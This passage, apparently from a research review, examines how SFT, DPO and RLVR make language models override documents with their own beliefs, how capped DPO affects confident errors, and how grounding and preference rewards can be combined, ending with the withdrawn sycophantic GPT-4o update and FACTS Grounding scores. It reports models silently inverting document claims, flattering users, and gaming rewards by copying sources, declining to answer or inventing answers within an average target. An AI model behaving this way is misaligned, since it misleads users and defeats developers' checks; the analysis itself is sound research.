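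A summary is faithful if it reports the claim as the document states it. The model may add a separate note that the claim is wrong. The FaithGap measures how much the model's own beliefs affect its reporting:

FaithGap = % of confirming documents reported faithfully − % of opposing documents reported faithfully

After SFT, Tülu 3 8B reported 95.9% of the confirming documents and 89.6% of the opposing ones faithfully, a gap of 6.3 points. After DPO, it reported 96.2% and 70.1% faithfully, a gap of 26.1 points. In OLMo 3 7B, DPO raised the gap from 5.0 to 11.3 points. RLVR then changed the gaps only slightly, to 23.2 points in Tülu 3 and 11.6 in OLMo 3.

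An unfaithful summary can hedge the claim, correct it, or refuse to report it. The worst kind is silent inversion, in which the summary states the opposite of the document without indicating the change. One document reported that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote that the study had found evidence refuting this claim, even though the prompt told it to report only what the document stated. If a warranty covered batteries for an unusually long fifty years, a silently inverted summary would lead the owner to believe that it did not.

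DPO made silent inversion much more common. On safety topics, such as vaccines and social prejudice, Tülu 3 70B inverted 6.2% of the opposing documents after SFT and 46.9% after DPO. Hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Readers can notice a hedge or a refusal, but they have to open the document to discover an inversion, and few people check sources.

These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the documents to sound authoritative. When they gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, they found only two silent inversions in 4,592 responses. The models still misreported many posts, but mostly by softening the claims.

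The effect of DPO also depends on the task. The table shows the FaithGap before and after DPO for five tasks: summarising a document directly, summarising it after reasoning, answering a question about its conclusion, judging whether it supported the claim, and copying out its conclusion.

| Task | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 6.3 → 26.1 | 4.2 → 31.2 | 5.0 → 11.3 | 12.3 → 24.7 |
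| Reasoning, then summary | 19.1 → 21.6 | 15.3 → 26.1 | 9.0 → 15.1 | 17.2 → 25.8 |
| Question answering | 26.3 → 23.2 | 13.0 → 35.1 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 14.8 |
| Judging support | 28.2 → 31.4 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 |
| Copying the conclusion | 1.2 → 12.1 | 1.0 → 2.5 | 6.7 → 3.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

The gap grew in 17 of the 20 comparisons. But on question answering, the task closest to the warranty example, Tülu 3 8B already had a gap of 26.3 points after SFT, and DPO reduced it slightly. Researchers who tested only that model on that task would have attributed the gap to SFT.

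The gap between how faithfully a model reports confirming and opposing documents can also widen while it becomes more faithful to both. When Tülu 3 8B reasoned before summarising, DPO raised its faithful reporting of opposing documents from 67.3% to 73.9% and of confirming documents from 86.4% to 95.5%, so the gap grew by 2.5 percentage points.

### Separating the stages and removing safety data

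Zahraei and colleagues then trained their own models from Llama 3.1 8B, using Tülu 3's data and methods. They trained one version on all the data. For the other, they removed examples in which the assistant refused, gave warnings or otherwise tried to avoid harm, and repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. The table gives the FaithGap in percentage points.

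| Training | All documents | Safety topics | Facts and maths | Contested topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 9.7 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| SFT, no safety data | 8.7 | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 21.8 | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 |
| SFT and DPO, no safety data | 20.2 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 |

Without safety data, the gap was 8.7 points after SFT, and DPO added another 11.5. SFT therefore seems to account for more than 40% of the final gap, which fits the earlier finding that instruction data alone made LLaMA-7B less faithful. However, that estimate assumes the base model had no gap, which the researchers did not test.

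Safety training seems to contribute less to unfaithfulness on safety topics than Zahraei and colleagues suggest when they call it a primary driver. Removing the safety data reduced the final gap on those topics by 7.5 points, but 32.9 points remained, and the gap on facts and maths grew. The filter may have missed some safety data, or a model may override claims it firmly disbelieves even without safety training. On contested topics, such as whether other universes exist, the gap was close to zero in every version, presumably because the model had no firm belief to put in place of the document's claim.

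The researchers suggest that DPO widens the gap because the preference data penalise faithful summaries of false or harmful claims. To check this, they had Tülu 3's reward model score pairs of responses, one faithful to the document and one not. The faithful response scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested topics and 78.6% on safety topics, so the reward model did not penalise faithfulness in general. But the faithful response scored higher in only 23.1% of pairs about documents with plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. A reward model that has learned to favour true statements over faithfulness to the document would behave this way.

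If preference data cause much of the damage, replacing them should help. Zahraei and colleagues took the released SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and ran DPO again with 1,119 new pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document and the rejected answer was an unfaithful one. The model reported 86.7% of opposing documents faithfully, compared with 74.1% after the original DPO, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. (The original gap is lower here than in the earlier results because this test used no system prompt, the general instruction that precedes a user's request.)

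This is encouraging, but the SFT model had already reported 88.4% of opposing documents faithfully before any DPO, with a gap of 6.3 points. The new pairs may therefore have avoided most of the damage from DPO without fixing the problems that remained after SFT. The original DPO stage also used far more pairs, so only a run with 1,119 ordinary pairs could show whether the content of the new pairs made the difference. The researchers did not test whether the retrained model became less capable or less safe.

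### How both studies can be right

Yang and colleagues find that preference training adds little to sycophancy, while Zahraei and colleagues find that it greatly widens the FaithGap. Both tested Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, so different models can't explain the disagreement. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed during DPO.

| Measure | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers (SycEval) | −5.8 | +3.3 |
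| Siding with the user's opinions (Perez) | +7.2 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy in personal advice (ELEPHANT) | −0.8 | +4.0 |
| FaithGap in summaries | +19.8 | +6.3 |

The results are compatible because they describe different behaviours, and DPO can easily affect one more than the other. The sycophancy benchmarks measure how far a user's views influence the model when no documents are supplied, while the FaithGap test measures how far the model's own beliefs override a document when there is no user pressure.

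The same training stage can improve a model's resistance to user pushback while making it less faithful to documents. A model that relies more on its own beliefs should be better at resisting a user who disputes a correct answer, but also more likely to override a document. Tülu 3 fits this pattern, since DPO made it abandon fewer correct answers but widened its FaithGap. OLMo 3 doesn't, because it abandoned more correct answers and its FaithGap also widened.

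The two studies also report their results in ways that exaggerate the contrast. Yang and colleagues compare total scores, which include sycophancy that was already in the base model. Zahraei and colleagues emphasise that DPO quadrupled the gap in Tülu 3 8B, but the gap started at only 6.3 points. In their controlled run, DPO added only about 1.3 times as much to the gap as SFT had.

Better preference data should therefore do more to stop a model from overriding documents than to stop it from agreeing with users. Neither study had a user dispute a supplied document, so they don't show which training stage would make an assistant give in to an owner who insists that the warranty covers the battery.

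### Confident errors and bounded margins

A model that puts its own beliefs ahead of a document does more harm when it is confident and wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured confident errors on 22,267 short factual questions asked without documents. They counted a wrong answer as confident if the model gave the answer's words an average probability of at least 95%. The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B over the course of its training.

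| Checkpoint | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors, and DPO added more of them than any other stage. Most of the confident answers were still correct at every stage, but confidence became a less reliable sign of a correct answer. Growing confidence can't fully explain the FaithGap, because RLVR increased Tülu 3 8B's confident errors but slightly narrowed its gap in summaries.

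Huang and colleagues report 10 to 35 times as many confident errors in the finished models as in the base models, across five model families. The exact multiples are doubtful because the paper gives inconsistent counts for some models, such as both 1,768 and 924 for the finished version of Qwen3-8B. Still, every comparison in the paper between a base model and its finished version shows a large increase.

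These errors are hard to catch afterwards. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to the same questions, the finished models kept giving the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. Five methods that don't change the model's training, such as asking it to check its answer, removed at most 8.3% of the confident errors in Llama 3 8B.

Huang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the DPO loss, −log σ(β × m). As in the description of F-DPO, m measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. DPO pushes m upwards with a strength proportional to σ(−β × m), which is 50% of its maximum when β × m is 0 and about 2% when β × m is 3.8, but never reaches zero. They argue that a model that doesn't know which answer is true can keep lowering the loss by becoming more certain, without learning any facts.

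The mathematics shows only that DPO always pushes m upwards, and m can grow because the rejected answer becomes less probable, without the model becoming confident in any answer. The DPO loss also can't explain the increases after SFT and RLVR, which don't use it.

Their remedy, bounded dynamic margin DPO, puts a cap on the margin:

loss = −log σ(min(β × m, cap))

cap = 3.8 × e^(−H ÷ ln V)

H is the entropy of the starting model's probabilities for the next token, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The cap is 3.8 if the starting model gives all the probability to one token and about 1.4 if it gives every token the same probability. Once β × m reaches the cap, the loss stops changing, so the model learns nothing more from that pair. The model therefore stops learning sooner on questions where it started out very uncertain of the answer.

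The margin in F-DPO has the opposite effect, but it applies only to pairs with factuality labels. The cap is for ordinary preference pairs, which have no such labels.

Huang and colleagues compared ordinary and capped DPO on an instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B that made 1,615 confident errors at the start.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
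|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

After eight passes, the capped version made 35.3% fewer confident errors than the ordinary one, and its accuracy had not fallen. After one pass, it made only 2.4% fewer. Huang and colleagues describe the ten-pass run as a stress test, so the larger figure mainly shows that the cap protects against overtraining. The model already made 1,615 confident errors before this stage. One pass of ordinary DPO added just 15, and ten passes of the capped version eliminated only 135, so changing the preference objective left most of this model's earlier confident errors in place.

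## Can one training run serve both aims?

Even a developer with reliable scores for both grounding and preference has to combine them, because reinforcement learning needs a single signal for each answer. How the developer combines them can determine which answers the model learns to give.

Suppose GRPO samples four answers to the question about the battery. One judge scores an answer 1 if the warranty supports every claim in it, and 0 otherwise. A second judge scores it 1 if it seems better than an answer from the starting model.

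| Answer | Grounded | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| "The document does not mention batteries." | 1 | 0 |
| "Yes, your battery is covered for two years." | 0 | 1 |
| "Yes, the 24-month term includes the battery." | 0 | 1 |
| "No, warranties never cover batteries." | 0 | 0 |

A partial answer that scores 1 on both would be best, but the model hasn't produced one here, and GRPO can reinforce only what the model produces. Until it produces such an answer, the combined signal determines whether training moves the model towards the plain statement or the confident yes.

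### Adding the scores

The simplest method is a weighted sum:

reward = a × grounded + b × preferred

With both weights at 1, the four rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO's signals are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The plain statement gets the same signal as the two ungrounded answers.

Doubling the weight on grounding breaks the tie, producing signals of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. But a larger weight also risks giving more credit to evasive or trivial answers that happen to be grounded, and the developer has to choose the weight before seeing how it affects the model.

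Weighted sums also have a blind spot. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which neither aim can improve without loss to the other. Imagine three versions of an assistant that score between 0 and 1 on each aim, and get the same scores on every answer. A cautious version gets 0.9 for grounding and 0.2 for preference, an eager version gets 0.2 and 0.9, and a balanced version gets 0.5 and 0.5. All three are on the front. If grounding has weight w and preference has weight 1 − w, their totals are:

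- cautious: 0.2 + 0.7w
- eager: 0.9 − 0.7w
- balanced: 0.5

The better of the first two totals is always at least 0.55, so no weight selects the balanced version. On a graph of the two scores, the balanced version lies below the straight line between the other two, and a weighted sum can't reach points below such a line. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the term "convex coverage set" for the points that weighted sums can reach. This set is only a subset of the front.

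How much this matters depends on whether the developer cares about averages or single answers. An assistant that chose at random between the cautious and eager styles would average 0.55 on both aims, higher than the balanced version, but half of its answers would be poorly grounded. A developer who wanted no answer to score below 0.4 on either aim would need the balanced version, and couldn't get it by adjusting the weights on the two aims. Multiplying the two scores would select it, because its product is 0.25, compared with 0.18 for each of the others.

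Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, respond to this problem by ranking answers. Any answer that no other answer beats goes into the first rank, where "beats" means at least as good on every score and better on one. The next rank contains the answers that only first-rank answers beat, and so on. The signal is:

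signal = number of ranks − rank + 1 + β × (r − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's weighted sum, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its rank, and β is at most 1. In the battery example, the first three answers share the first rank and the last is in the second. Equal weights give signals of 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the tie remains. With 70% of the weight on grounding and β at 1, the signals become 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Ranking therefore keeps balanced answers from being eliminated, but the developer still has to state that grounding matters more. Li and colleagues designed the method to balance accuracy against the number of tools an assistant calls.

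DPO has its own version of the weighted sum. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, label each pair of answers separately for each aim and add up the losses:

loss = w × DPO loss for the first aim + (1 − w) × DPO loss for the second

When the two aims favour different answers in a pair, the loss is lowest at σ(β × m) = w, where w is the weight on the first aim and m is how far training has moved the model towards the answer that aim favours. For the plain statement and a confident yes, equal weights give m = 0, so the model learns nothing from the pair. If grounding has a weight of 0.9 and β is 1, training raises the odds of the plain statement over the confident yes until they are nine times their starting value.

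Xie and colleagues put the weight for each objective in the prompt, so that one model can serve users who want different mixtures. That would suit grounding well, since someone reading a contract needs answers that stay closer to the source than someone naming a bakery does. But they found that an earlier method of this kind gave answers whose scores overlapped heavily even when the weights differed, so the weights only partly controlled the model's answers. Their own tests cover safety and general helpfulness.

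### Setting a minimum for grounding

A developer may not know how much preference a grounded answer is worth, but may know that at least 90% of answers should be grounded. That is a constraint: make average preference as high as possible while keeping the grounded share at or above a target τ. The standard way to train for it uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a weight that adjusts itself:

reward = preferred + λ × (grounded − τ)

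new λ = λ + η × (τ − grounded share), or 0 if that is negative

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. λ rises when too few answers are grounded, which gives grounding more weight, and falls when more than enough are.

With λ at 0, the signals for the four battery answers are −1, 1, 1 and −1, so training at first pushes the model away from the plain statement. Only a quarter of the answers are grounded. If that share stays the same, with τ at 0.9 and η at 0.5 (both invented), λ rises by 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 per update. On the fourth update it passes 1, where the plain statement and the confident yes tie. At λ = 3 the signals are 1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15.

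The main risk comes from applying the constraint to an average. Grounding and preference conflict when a question concerns something missing from the document. If one question in ten were like this, a model could invent an answer to every one of them and still meet a 90% target by answering the rest faithfully. A target that the model can't reach is also risky, because λ keeps rising until preference has almost no effect on training.

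Some work uses the formula without the self-adjusting weight. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to select prompt examples that make a language model accept a new fact without retraining it. An earlier method rewarded its program only for getting the fact accepted, and the program learned to leave out the examples that keep related facts from changing. Wang and colleagues subtracted fixed penalties from the reward for changing related facts and for failing on reworded questions. They acknowledge that fixed penalties do not solve the constrained problem.

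With Llama-3.2-3B, the new method preserved related facts 63.4% of the time, up from 41.0%. Acceptance of the new fact also rose, from 87.1% to 91.1%, while success on reworded questions fell from 79.1% to 77.7%. This fits the view that training damages what the reward leaves out. But the new program could also choose from more kinds of example, so the penalties may not account for all of the improvement.

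### Normalizing each score separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trace part of the trouble with weighted sums to the order of GRPO's steps. GRPO adds the scores first and normalizes the total, which discards information. If one of two answers has a total of 0 and the other has 1, their signals are −1 and 1. If the second answer meets both aims and has a total of 2, the signals are still −1 and 1. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 0.71 in place of 1.)

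Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each score within the group before adding:

signal = (grounded − its average) ÷ its standard deviation + (preferred − its average) ÷ its standard deviation

When two answers are compared, an answer that meets both aims then gets 2 instead of 1. A final step rescales the signals across the whole batch of questions so that they don't grow as developers add more scores. Developers can also weight each normalized score.

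For the battery answers, the grounding scores become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and the preference scores become −1, 1, 1 and −1. Adding them gives 0.73, 0.42, 0.42 and −1.58 before the final rescaling. The plain statement now gets the strongest positive signal, though both confident answers still get a positive one.

The plain statement wins only because grounding is rarer in this group. If two answers had been grounded and only one preferred, the preferred, ungrounded answer would have scored 0.73 by the same arithmetic, and the grounded ones 0.42. GDPO therefore favours whichever quality the model currently shows less often, which may not be the one the developer cares about.

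Separate normalization can also magnify trivial differences. If the preference judge gave finer scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.70, they would normalize to the same −1, 1, 1 and −1. A difference that no user would notice could then count as much as the difference between a supported and an invented claim.

### Counting preference only when the answer is grounded

A gate makes one reward depend on another. Liu and colleagues describe a general form in which an answer keeps its credit for one score only if a second score reaches a threshold. When preference counts only for grounded answers, the total is:

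reward = grounded × (1 + preferred)

An ungrounded answer gets 0 no matter how much people like it, a grounded answer gets 1, and a grounded answer that people prefer gets 2. The battery answers get 1, 0, 0 and 0, which normalize to 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. As long as at least one answer in the group is grounded, this is the only one of the four methods that pushes the model away from the confident yes regardless of the weights and the mix of answers.

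If no answer is grounded, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. That wastes training time, but it is probably better than separate normalization, which would still reinforce whichever ungrounded answer the judge scored highest.

The larger risk is that even a useless answer scores at least 1 if it is grounded. A model that copies an irrelevant sentence from the warranty gets that point every time, and it may never learn to give answers that score 2. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the easier reward only when the model also earns the harder one, because models tend to collect easy rewards first. Grounding is often easier than usefulness, and models have achieved it by copying from their sources or declining to answer. On that advice, a developer should reward grounding only in useful answers.

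Preference is a bad choice for that role. Reversing the gate, so that grounding counts only for preferred answers, gives the battery answers signals of −1, 1, 1 and −1, as if grounding didn't matter. A minimum standard of usefulness would work better, since the plain statement might pass it even if no one preferred it.

None of these methods protects against a judge that makes mistakes. The next table shows what happens if the grounding judge wrongly accepts the first confident yes.

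| Method | Plain statement, no error | Confident yes, no error | Plain statement, after error | Confident yes, after error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Multiplier with λ = 3 | 1.61 | −0.23 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Separate normalization | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Gate | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.30 | 1.51 |

If the judge mistakenly marks the confident yes as grounded, every method rewards that answer most, because it then appears both grounded and preferred. Such errors are common enough to matter, since even the judges that Jacovi and colleagues chose for FACTS Grounding often accepted ungrounded answers. Training would also push the model toward answers that cause these errors, because an ungrounded answer that the judge wrongly accepts gets a higher reward than an honest one that people find dull.

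### Experiments on combined rewards

Most experiments on combining rewards test other pairs of aims. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems correctly in no more than 4,000 tokens. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a difficult competition. In the gated versions, an answer earned credit for being short only if it was also correct.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
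|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Summed rewards (GRPO) | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate normalization (GDPO) | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with a gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with a gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate and separate normalization each recovered about three points of the accuracy that summed rewards had lost. Only using both raised accuracy above the original model's, and it did so by allowing more long answers. On MATH, an easier test, accuracy stayed between 93.2% and 94.1% throughout, so the method of combining rewards mattered mainly where the two aims were hard to reconcile.

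Adjusting weights worked poorly without the gate. A smaller model learned to meet the length limit within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell at first. In the 7B model, halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect. With the gate, lowering the weight changed behaviour steadily, as a developer would expect.

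Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler possible fix, which was to remove the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. On a task that required models to call software tools in a set format, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way never produced the correct format. The same model produced it 76.3% of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, combine the aims at a later point. Their method calculates a separate gradient for each reward, which is the direction of change to the model's weights that would raise that reward fastest. It then handles two cases differently:

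- If the gradients broadly agree, the method reduces the difference in their lengths, so that a stronger one doesn't drown out a weaker one.
- If they point in opposing directions, it removes the part of one that works against the other.

When one aim has priority, only the secondary gradient changes. With g for grounding and p for preference, the rule would be:

adjusted p = p − (g · p ÷ |g|²) × g

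In an invented example, a model has just two weights, g is (2, 0) and p is (−1, 1). The plain sum is (1, 1), so adding p cancels half of the progress on grounding. The product g · p is −2 and |g|² is 4, so the adjusted p is (0, 1). The total is then (2, 1), which keeps all of the progress on grounding and the part of p that doesn't interfere with it.

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to be both helpful and harmless. The table shows average scores over three sets of requests and includes two versions of their method, each with one part removed.

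| Method | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| ORPG without the length adjustment | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| ORPG without the conflict rule | 5.563 | 6.859 |

ORPG improved both scores, mostly by balancing the two gradients, which pointed in broadly the same direction for most of the training. Its rule for conflicting gradients added little because it applied in only 6.5% of updates on average. The scores appear to come from the same reward models that guided training, so people might not notice an improvement of this size.

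In maths, ORPG raised average accuracy by 1.1 points to 66.7% and shortened answers by 19%. GRPO, GDPO and a third method shortened answers even more, but their accuracy fell to about 59% to 61%. ORPG gave wrong answers no credit for being short, which may explain part of its lead.

Comparing gradients could also settle part of the argument about grounding. The gradients for grounding and preference should often oppose each other if the two conflict in training itself. If the conflict instead comes from how developers measure preference, replacing hurried votes with careful ones should bring the gradients closer together. Fang and colleagues' results on helpfulness and harmlessness are a weak guide here because they come from training on general instructions, few of which probably set those two aims against each other. A harder test for grounding and preference would use questions whose documents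 lack the answer.

Some experiments come closer to answering the question. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) used GDPO to train a model that searches before it answers. *GRACE* paired a reward for faithful reasoning with one for correct answers. Naseem and colleagues compared whole reward models, but not ways to combine separate scores. A direct test would train the same model on the same documents with each of the four methods, then have both careful and hurried readers compare the answers.

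### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Adding a reward signal can weaken the ones already in use, as an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

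OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The battery example shows how this can happen without anyone lowering a weight. With a weight of 2 on grounding and 1 on preference, the plain statement had the strongest signal (1.41, compared with 0 for each confident yes). If a thumbs-up score is added with a weight of 1, and users approve of the same two answers that the preference judge liked, the rewards become 2, 2, 2 and 0. The signals return to 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the plain statement no longer has a stronger signal than the confident yeses.

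This was not a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change may have contributed. The updated model also failed by giving flattery and bad personal advice rather than by making unsupported claims about documents. Still, OpenAI had tested the changes individually and found them beneficial, so the case is good evidence that a signal can look useful when tested alone and do harm when combined with other changes.

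The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward because they also relied partly on users' approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the user trial's results.

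OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when user trials look good. This commitment applies to releasing the model as a whole and doesn't specify how to combine the rewards during training.

### How FACTS Grounding combines the two

The FACTS Grounding benchmark has to solve a similar problem when it scores answers, because an answer can be fully grounded and say almost nothing. Its scoring rule is a product of two checks:

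score = eligible × grounded

In Google DeepMind (2024), a quality judge first checks whether an answer is eligible, meaning that it sufficiently addresses the request. A grounding judge then checks the answer's claims. An answer that fails either check gets a score of 0.

As a training reward, this would be a gate of the kind that Liu and colleagues recommend, because an evasive answer would get no reward for being grounded. If all four battery answers were eligible, their scores would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. But eligibility requires little, so the plain statement and the fuller partial answer would score the same, and this reward alone would not train a model to prefer the more informative one. ContextualJudgeBench, by contrast, also compares how complete two answers are when both are faithful.

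The bar was especially low in the first version of the benchmark, because Jacovi and colleagues disqualified an answer only if all three judges found it ineligible. Each judge agreed with the reference labels on only 67% to 70% of a test set, so requiring unanimity protected good answers but let some poor ones through. Disqualification lowered the models' average scores by at most 2.9 points, but it moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash.

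Cheng and colleagues published scores for the second version in December 2025. It uses the same prompts but only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |

The best score fell from 83.6% in the first version to 74.2% in the second, but the judges also changed, so the drop doesn't show that models got worse. Within the second version, newer models didn't reliably score higher than older ones. Claude 4.5 Opus scored about seven points above its predecessor, while GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. GPT-5.1 also did worse than GPT-5 on the tests of memory (43.2% against 55.8%) and web search (62.4% against 77.7%), so a trade-off specific to grounding probably doesn't explain its low score.
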